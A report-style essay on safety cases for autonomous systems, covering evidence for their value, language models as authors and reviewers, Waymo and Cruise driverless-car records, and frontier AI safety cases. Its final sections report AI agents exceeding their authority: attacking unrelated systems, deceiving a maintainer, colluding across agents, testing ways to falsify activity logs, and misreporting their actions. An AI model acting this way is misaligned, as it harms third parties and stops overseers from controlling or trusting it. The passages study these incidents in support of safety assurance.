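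Ten companies wanted the case to show that they had followed the rules. Stålhane and Myklebust compare the author of such a case to the system provider's lawyer, whose job is to clear the company of blame. Leveson's complaint is close to this. Compliance still has some value because a standard gives everyone a minimum set of requirements, and requiring a standard is easier than writing hundreds of requirements from scratch. Compliance is less helpful when no standard covers an agent's most important behaviour.

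Communication is a better reason to write a case. Software developers can learn from a case why they have to include a second sensor or a safe state, and a developer who understands the reason may suggest a better solution. But only five of the companies stressed communication and building a safety culture, so this may have been a secondary benefit for many of the others.

These are small numbers from group interviews, and a company that did not mention a benefit may still have experienced it. The researchers also acknowledge that they interviewed nobody who did practical work on a safety-critical system, such as a software developer or mechanical engineer. They therefore heard about better communication mainly from the people who write and assess the cases.

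### Little evidence about outcomes

There is very little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, as distinct from whether companies find them useful. Habli and colleagues at the University of York, who work on safety cases and so have reason to want them to succeed, wrote in 2020 that the evidence for their value was poor. They described reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

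The main study of effectiveness that Habli and colleagues found was done for NASA by Rinehart and colleagues and published in 2017. It identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and offer a more efficient route to certification. However, the study relied entirely on published literature, little of it systematic, and on what interviewees said about their own work. In 2020, Graydon turned these broad claims into testable hypotheses, such as whether one form of argument gives a particular person more of a particular benefit than an alternative does. Habli and colleagues consider the hypotheses useful but object that they leave out the type of system and the setting.

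Wilkinson points to a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra on the British safety case system. Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases helped organisations identify and control hazards, partly because some had never examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, so it does not show whether fewer people were hurt.

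Accident statistics have not settled the question either. In her 2011 paper, Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and says that North Sea data do not support it. By 2014, Leveson was calling it "dicey at best" to link national accident rates to a style of regulation, and noted that Britain's good record on workplace safety began at least a century before safety cases. She also pointed to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record without using safety cases. Wilkinson replies that one organisation running a few similar classes of submarine can prescribe rules far more easily than a regulator dealing with dozens of companies and many kinds of oil installation.

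A rough calculation shows why better statistics are unlikely. Suppose a typical installation has one major accident per 1,000 years of operation, and safety cases halve that rate. A study that compared equal amounts of operation with and without safety cases would need about 68 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take about 45,000 years of operation in each group, or 150 years with 300 installations in each. Researchers would also have to make sure the groups did not differ in anything else that affects safety, such as the quality of their regulators.

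Experiments on assessors are much more practical. Researchers could hide the shelf problem in the inspection robot's file, then give some assessors a structured case and others the same evidence as ordinary reports. If 40% of assessors found the problem in the reports and 70% found it in the structured case, about 42 assessors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A second version could ask half the assessors to confirm the claim and half to refute it, which would test Leveson's objection directly. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. That question is narrower, because a different structure may not lead to a better decision.

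Such an experiment would measure whether people notice flaws, but not whether operators act on them. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how a safety case changes what people do, and to compare it with credible alternatives. They point out that producing a case always has some effect, if only because it uses money and time that could have gone to other safety work. For example, a company that spends £400,000 on a case like the Nimrod's has that much less to spend on inspecting fuel pipes.

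Until there is better evidence, an operator has reason to write a safety case for an agent, but the mere existence of a safety case is little reason to trust it. It is sensible to record what changed because of the case. If a year's work on it has led to no new test, restriction or piece of equipment, either the original design was unusually good or nobody looked seriously for problems.

### Language models as authors

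Large safety cases take a long time to write and review, so researchers have tried to get language models to help. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

Language models have had mixed results in writing safety cases. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 had moderate success producing safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation but lacked some of the necessary knowledge of the field. A 2025 study found model-written cases "relatively good" but not good enough to certify critical systems without human involvement. Newer models may well write better cases, but they still cannot account for the shelves in the nuclear store unless someone gives them that information.

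Using software to write safety cases could also remove one of their benefits. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their own system. An engineer who has to justify replacing a shelf with a laboratory cone has to think about what the LiDAR detects, but might never do so if a language model wrote a plausible justification instead. Asking a model to argue that a system is safe also gives it the same one-sided task that Leveson objects to giving people.

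### Language models as reviewers and critics

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to instruct GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed assurance cases from healthcare, computing and the car industry, and the researchers measured whether the reviews were coherent, useful and informative. DeepSeek-R1 performed best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models could find and describe some problems but sometimes invented things or made comments too general to help the developers. The researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. A model could score well on the study's measures and still miss the flaw most likely to hurt someone.

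Language models may be better suited to attacking a case than to supporting one, because a bad objection mostly wastes time while a bad supporting argument can hide a danger. Rohlinger and colleagues studied 171 defeaters, or objections, that a language model had written in an earlier project about two real assurance cases. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. One objection was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses and assumed that it would always respond in time. Another was vague, saying only that the effectiveness of the car's radar was uncertain.

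For each defeater, two safety experts scored the descriptions of what was wrong, where in the case the problem lay and why it mattered. They gave a description 0 if it was missing or unsuitable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

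| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is wrong | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The experts agreed least about why an objection mattered, which is arguably what a safety decision depends on most. For the cruise control, they gave the same score 42 times out of 75, slightly less often than chance would predict. Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, can exaggerate disagreement when most scores are the same, as they were here, and two people are a tiny sample. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat an expert's approval of a case as an objective measurement.

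Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to score the defeaters automatically, using examples on which the experts had agreed. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match with the experts' labels. This could help a team sort a long list, but the software learned from the easier examples, and consistent scores can still be wrong. A program that gave the top score to every explanation of why an objection mattered would have matched the first expert on 55 of the 75 cruise control defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Graydon, which suggests that a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

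### Cheap arguments and scarce assessors

Long assurance cases already encourage superficial review. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues describe how reviewers who have to dig the argument out of hundreds of pages may check its presentation instead of its content. Reviewers also tend to know much less about the system than its developers. Language models could make both problems worse by producing more text, in a more convincing style, with almost no effort from the developer.

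An assessor who spent five minutes on each of 500 pages and an hour on each of 400 supporting documents would need about 440 hours for the review. Someone with 1,600 hours a year could complete three or four. If language models increased the number of submissions to ten a year, the assessor would have only 160 hours for each and would have to skip nearly two-thirds of the work. Automated objections also take time to sort through. An expert who spent 20 minutes on each of 171 defeaters would need 57 hours.

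A second language model could check the first one's case, but it might miss the same errors. Someone would still have to confirm the evidence, because a model can check that a stopping trial appears in the right place in the argument but cannot tell from the report alone whether the trial took place as described.

Regulators could protect their assessors' time by limiting the length of the main argument and requiring the developer to resolve automated objections before submission. They could also require a named engineer to answer for each important claim. Stålhane and Myklebust consider it crucial that the technical specialists own the content of a safety case. An assessor can test this by asking the responsible engineers to explain a few claims in person. For the inspection robot, the assessor might ask why the whiskers cut the motor power directly instead of sending a signal to the navigation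 software. An engineer who worked on the hazard should be able to answer in a minute or two.

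## How has the evidence for driverless vehicles been judged?

Driverless taxis are the clearest example so far of an autonomous agent in heavy public use under regulatory oversight. Their developers write safety cases, and companies have to report crashes, so outsiders can check some of the claims.

### From 275 million miles to 271 million

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the usual formula for failure-free trials, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers would take more than 10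 billion miles. At the time, no developer had driven much more than a million. *Driving to Safety* concluded that test driving was not a practical way to settle the question.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has now covered almost the whole distance in service. It reports having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

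This does not meet RAND's test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding car ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco. If one death counts against the fleet, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two it is 578 million. An analyst could exclude deaths that the driverless car could not have prevented, but would have to exclude the same kind of death from the death rate for human drivers. That rate also covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths, and does not report them separately.

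### What the crash comparisons show

Injuries are common enough to compare driverless cars with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Its human baseline comes from police crash records and estimates of total miles driven, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the baseline (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). They also had statistically significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than the baseline for any of the 11 crash types.

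That is the peer-reviewed result. Waymo has since applied the same methods to its longer record:

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |

The top row has only three crashes, so even if chance is the only source of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even 85% would be a large improvement, but the row combines deaths with serious injuries, and a car could in principle reduce one more than the other.

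About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Waymo's cars improve least on front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. In many of these, another vehicle probably ran into the back of a Waymo.

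In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an outside check titled *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. IIHS researchers read federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 public-road crashes in which the automation was driving. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%, and errors in judging the reports would add further uncertainty. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

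The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of this study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Because the reductions in airbag deployments and injuries are almost the same, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the lower injury rate.

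In insurance data covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Comparing Waymo with the latest cars answers another objection, that the human average includes many old cars.

All of this evidence is about Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which covers every company but cannot show how often any of them crashes. Driverless systems can perform very differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and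 on a test track at the University of Michigan (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

### What the safety cases claim

Waymo uses a safety case to argue that its cars are safe enough before it releases each version of the system. It breaks down the top-level goal, an "absence of unreasonable risk", by hazard. It then sets acceptance criteria covering the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way the company runs the service, and tests each candidate version against them. Waymo does not base its safety claim on its crash record, but uses crash data afterwards to check whether the process worked.

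Waymo has published its method but not its complete safety case, so outsiders can't see which claims the case makes about roadworks, for example, or how strong the evidence for them is. An independent auditor found that one part of the operation, the remote staff who advise cars in confusing situations, follows industry good practice. Waymo describes the safety case as an independent analysis of its approval process. A nuclear assessor would accept that description only if people outside the development team had done the analysis.

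Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, published the framework of its safety case in 2021. The framework divides the claim that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads into five main claims: that the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Readers can usefully look for missing claims, but they cannot judge the test results meant to support those made.

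UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the developer should address or justify setting aside, and it calls for an independent assessment of the result. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving or require a particular number of road miles. It also calls for measurements tied to individual claims, so that developers can use problems on the road to identify which claim was false. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or customer insists on it, and a company can follow it without publishing anything. If it publishes nothing, passengers and other road users depend on the assessor and the regulator having seen the full evidence.

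### Cruise and the missing seconds of video

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a minor collision, but choosing it safely depended on the software correctly identifying what had happened.

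Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

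Cruise hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to officials but had not told them about the dragging. The firm did not conclude that staff had meant to deceive anyone, but it criticised an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

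One crash is poor evidence of how often a fleet crashes, and this one began with a human driver's mistake. Cruise might have kept its permits if it had described the dragging on the first day, although the DMV also had a safety problem to deal with. The omission did more damage because regulators rely on the developer for sensor logs, video and mileage. If they can't trust its account of one crash, they have little reason to trust the rest of its safety case. Outsiders couldn't calculate the crash rate independently either. IIHS later identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars but didn't have the cars' mileage.

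### Waymo's closed lanes and school buses

Waymo's freeway service shows how a fleet with a good crash record can still lose permission to operate. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, and that higher speeds make collisions more severe. Waymo therefore knew about these hazards from the start.

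By June 2026, Waymo cars had driven onto closed freeways at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. Waymo withdrew from freeways and recalled all 3,871 vehicles for a software fix. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

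Waymo's driverless cars started returning to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV banned the company's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the remedy.

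Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and that its cars hit nothing there, so these events would not have appeared in the crash comparisons. The DMV acted on the hazard of a car among road workers, without waiting for an injury. The record from city streets was also weak evidence about freeways, because freeways were new to the operating domain.

The second fix will need its own evidence. To show that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 freeway closures, Waymo would need to test them on about 3,000 closures without an error. It could run many of these tests in simulation or with a specialist behind the wheel, but they would have to include the awkward layouts that the earlier versions got wrong.

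The school bus recall raises a similar question about repairs. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In late 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on before the lights went off. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, so a car that calculated it was in the bus's way could drive on. A sensible rule about not blocking buses had overridden a more important rule that protects children, and better sensors would not have prevented this.

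Waymo updated the software in November 2025. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that the cars were now better than human drivers in this respect (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. Waymo says it has made further improvements and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Both claims may be true of the software at the time, but the number of citations also depends on how often a camera or a police officer is there to see a violation.

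### What the law asks for

| Law or proposal | What the developer has to show | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | Law since May 2024; the government planned full operation for the second half of 2027 |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | No unreasonable risk, supported by a safety case, testing and monitoring in use | Adopted in June 2026; national adoption continues |
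| US federal proposals | Rules on how automated vehicles behave on the road | In development in July 2026 |

The British phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on careless driving, under which a court asks whether somebody drove as well as a careful and competent driver would. It therefore covers conduct as well as results. A driver who passes a stopped school bus falls short of the standard even if no child is near and the driver has never crashed. The Act leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles, so developers can't yet derive a test from the statute alone. The Act also makes a company answerable for how its vehicles drive, and makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold safety information. Under that law, prosecutors as well as the licensing authority could have pursued Cruise for what it left out.

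The UN rules rely more heavily on the assurance case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the requirements as a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a documented safety case, and monitoring after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance figure. Countries that approve vehicles before sale can have an authority examine the case. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the same document might get much less scrutiny. National rules will also take time. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards "in the coming years".

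In the United States, states have traditionally licensed drivers while the federal government regulates vehicles, and a driverless car is both driver and vehicle. The House of Representatives passed a bill for a national framework in 2017, but it never became law. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety case. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Trump administration was working on requirements for how the vehicles behave. California adopted rules in April 2026 that let the DMV restrict part of a fleet's operations. The DMV used them to restrict Waymo's freeway operations, whereas in 2023 it had suspended Cruise's driverless permits entirely.

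Good safety evidence does not guarantee that driverless vehicles will be permitted. In November 2026, a bill to allow driverless taxis failed in a District of Columbia council committee on a 3–3 vote. Ibrahim, a critic of the decision, writes in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* that the main objection was the effect on existing workers.

### Is "better than people" a good enough target?

A strong practical argument for comparing driverless cars with human drivers is that people will travel anyway, so keeping a safer car off the road leaves them with a more dangerous one. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* makes this argument. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers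 cause.

Others think the comparison is too lenient. In CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, argues for holding driverless cars to a higher standard. The average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. As a hypothetical example, if such drivers covered 10% of the miles and had half of the crashes, the rest would crash at only 56% of the average rate. A car that crashes 68% less than average would then crash 42% less than these better drivers, but one that crashes 30% less than average would crash 26% more than they do.

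Waymo compares its cars with a simulated driver who is sober and watching the road, but only in tests of how well the cars avoid collisions. It cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The same lack of data will make it hard to check statistically whether a vehicle meets Britain's "careful and competent" standard.

An average can also hide a danger to one group. If a fleet prevented hundreds of injuries at intersections but caused a few among road workers, the total would look excellent even though the workers faced a new hazard. An absolute limit on particular behaviour, such as entering a closed lane, protects them better. An absolute limit on the overall failure rate is much harder to use, because at 25 mph Waymo would need to drive 7.5 billion miles without a failure to show that it met the driver-assistance architect's target.

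Comparison with human drivers seems most useful as a minimum standard. There is no good case for allowing a fleet on the road if it drives less safely than people, and a safer fleet still has to deal with the specific hazards it creates. Similarly, a British nuclear operator whose robot was safer than a person would still have to reduce risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

### Few machines and rare accidents

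Waymo's statistics depend on a volume of data that a nuclear site or a railway control room doesn't have. IIHS could compare 50 million driverless miles with about 222 billion human ones. If people had a serious accident once in 10,000 inspections, ten robots each doing 50 inspections a year would have to work for about 60 years without a serious accident to show that they did no worse. The human figure would be doubtful too, because few sites have records of tens of thousands of comparable inspections.

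Engineers of a driverless taxi fleet can learn from its many small accidents. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. An operator cannot plan to learn this way if the first serious failure could release radioactive material.

The way the closed lanes were handled would be easier to apply to other agents. A duty holder can decide in advance which events will lead it to suspend an agent even if nobody is hurt, such as a robot entering a no-go zone or a planning agent deferring a safety inspection without approval. It can require the supplier to hand over complete logs of every such event, including what the agent did after it first stopped. After a repair, it can keep the restriction in place until tests have covered the conditions that caused the failure. It can also treat a new room or a new task as Waymo should have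 treated freeways.

Sites could also pool their records, much as NHTSA collects crash reports from every driverless operator. The records would be comparable only if they included the software version, the type of work and the number of missions as well as the incidents.

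## What can a language-model developer give the operator of a safety-critical system?

Pooled records take years to build up, so a power station buying its first language-model agent has to decide without them. The company that trained the model holds most of what is known about it. Suppose the station wants the agent to plan turbine maintenance, where postponing the wrong job can eventually cause a reactor trip.

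The station first has to turn "the agent plans maintenance safely" into claims that someone can check. Suppose, using invented figures, that its safety analysis allows one extra reactor trip every ten years. The agent handles 2,000 jobs a year, and each job it wrongly postpones has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a trip. The agent can therefore wrongly postpone at most ten jobs a year, or 1 in 200. This is a modest target, and testing the agent on about 600 representative past jobs without a wrong postponement would support it with 95% confidence.

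Such a test could still miss a rare problem. If the station inspects one type of bearing only every eight years, last year's jobs may not include any of those inspections. An agent that misjudges this type of bearing could postpone all 40 inspections when they come due, four times the annual allowance.

The station would also have to show that the agent hands a job back when records are missing, that it changes only what it has authority to change, and that the version in use is the one the engineers tested. After an incident, an investigator would need to be able to reconstruct what the agent did.

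Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its test results and safeguards. Some also publish risk reports, which explain why they think the remaining dangers are acceptable. Outside evaluators publish their own findings. The table compares what these documents typically contain with what the station needs.

| What the station needs | What the documents usually contain | What is still missing |
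|---|---|---|
| Failure rates for each hazard | Scores on general tests of coding, reasoning and tool use; rates of some kinds of misbehaviour | A rate of wrong postponements on this station's records |
| Behaviour outside the operating domain | Results of attempts to provoke misuse; results on difficult or very long tasks | What the agent does when a reading is blank or the turbine is unfamiliar |
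| A fixed version | The name of the model, although some tests may have used an earlier version | Confirmation that the same model, instructions and filters will run at the station |
| Logs | Extracts that illustrate a finding | Complete records of every job, stored where the agent cannot alter them |
| Access for the assessor | Summaries; outside evaluators may see more under confidentiality agreements | A right for the station's assessor to see raw results and question the people who produced them |
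| Notice of changes | A new document with each major model | Warning of smaller changes, early enough to repeat the tests |

The station has the maintenance records and knows the turbine, so it can fill the first two gaps mostly by itself or with a specialist firm that builds the agent for it. It depends on the developer for most of the other gaps.

### Safety cases for the most capable models

Some developers have promised to provide more than test scores. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies write a safety case before making a major decision about a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). A third party would review the case, and the company's board or a regulator would use it to make the decision.

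Such a case can rest on three kinds of argument. The developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm (an inability argument), that safeguards contain a model that is capable enough, or that such a model can be trusted not to cause it. Buhl and colleagues expected the first cases to rely on inability because companies' existing safety policies already did so implicitly. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have since sketched an inability case for cyberattacks and a containment case.

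Buhl and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that anyone with a free online account can use. Their sketch treats the risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The sketch also limits how long the argument stays valid. It allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and the developer needs a new case once improvements exceed that allowance.

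An agent whose schedules led to the death of one maintenance worker every year would not breach that criterion. The figure is only an illustration, but company policies use a similar scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks as defined in California law and "systemic" risks as defined in European law. A developer could honestly satisfy all of these policies without considering the risks of work on a turbine.

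The focus is reasonable for a company whose model millions of people can use, since nobody else can judge whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But it doesn't answer the station's question, and the three arguments also work differently at a plant.

The developer's evidence is most useful for the trust argument, because the developer may have run large-scale tests of whether the model obeys prohibitions and reports its actions honestly. Most of those tests will have involved office work or programming, so the station would still need to repeat some of them with maintenance tasks. Inability is a poor argument for a capable planner, because any model that can rearrange a maintenance schedule can also postpone the wrong job. The station can remove that ability by letting the agent write only drafts. Containment also depends on the station, because it relies on the station's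 own maintenance database and approval rules, which the developer has never seen.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier model continues reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The post gives initial guidelines rather than a finished case.

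The guidelines cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and keep agents' records in storage that nobody can later edit.

The review process is more interesting to a safety-critical user. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 卜 writes that another staff member must look for flaws in the case, estimate the risk separately, and present both in a dissent report. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.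 A new problem that might invalidate the case triggers a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

A nuclear assessor would recognise much of this. The dissent report is an organised search for defeaters, and the pause rule resembles the limit on safety stops in the inspection robot's case. The main difference is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which earns money by releasing models. The guidelines let auditors check the case, but the auditors have no veto and so have less power than a nuclear regulator.

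The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express reports that they exclude internal and external use of the finished model. A case written under them might conclude that agents in training are very unlikely to break into other companies' computers, but the station could not use that conclusion to support a claim about bearings.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is somewhat closer to the operator's situation. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before customers get it. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, and increasingly on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the product as more people gain access. But a station that connects the model to its maintenance database has built a different product, and needs a review of that connection.

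### Why staying within authority became a central claim

An inability argument gets weaker as models improve, so developers have to rely more on containment and trust. In 2026, several agents that were capable of doing their tasks took unauthorised actions, which cast doubt on both containment and trust.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. According to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the models were Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lu and Bengio (2026) explain in *AI Safety* that AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, and that the developers' cyber-security classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity, were off so that the tests could measure the models' full capabilities. In one case, an agent targeted a real software project unrelated to its assignment, deceived the project's maintainer, and continued after someone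 had identified the danger.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but with a sample this small, the true rate under these conditions could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The station should not expect that rate from a maintenance planner, which would have no internet access and no instructions to attack anything. Still, the result shows that a capable model does not always keep to its assigned targets. The affected runs averaged nearly two unsanctioned actions each, so a monitor that stopped the agent at the first one might have prevented some of the rest.

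In a much larger incident in July, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Lu and Bengio, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. An OpenAI team had noticed some unauthorised communication in May but did not recognise its significance. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had also tested, on a small scale, ways to falsify their activity records. A station should therefore take its logs from the maintenance database and the network, rather than from the agent's own report of its actions.

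Anthropic's incidents show how an agent's authority can rest on a mistaken description of its environment. The agents' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to three organisations. One older model continued even after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped.

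The incident most like maintenance planning involved a gym class. An Australian user asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately asked it to undo this, but it could not. A planning agent that has to bring forward a pump repair might similarly drop another job to make room. The station's database should block that change even if the agent judges it to be allowed.

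OpenAI then found the same kind of problem in a model it had planned to release. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to proceed without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI shelved the release and confirmed in its November post that it had done so to meet its safety standards.

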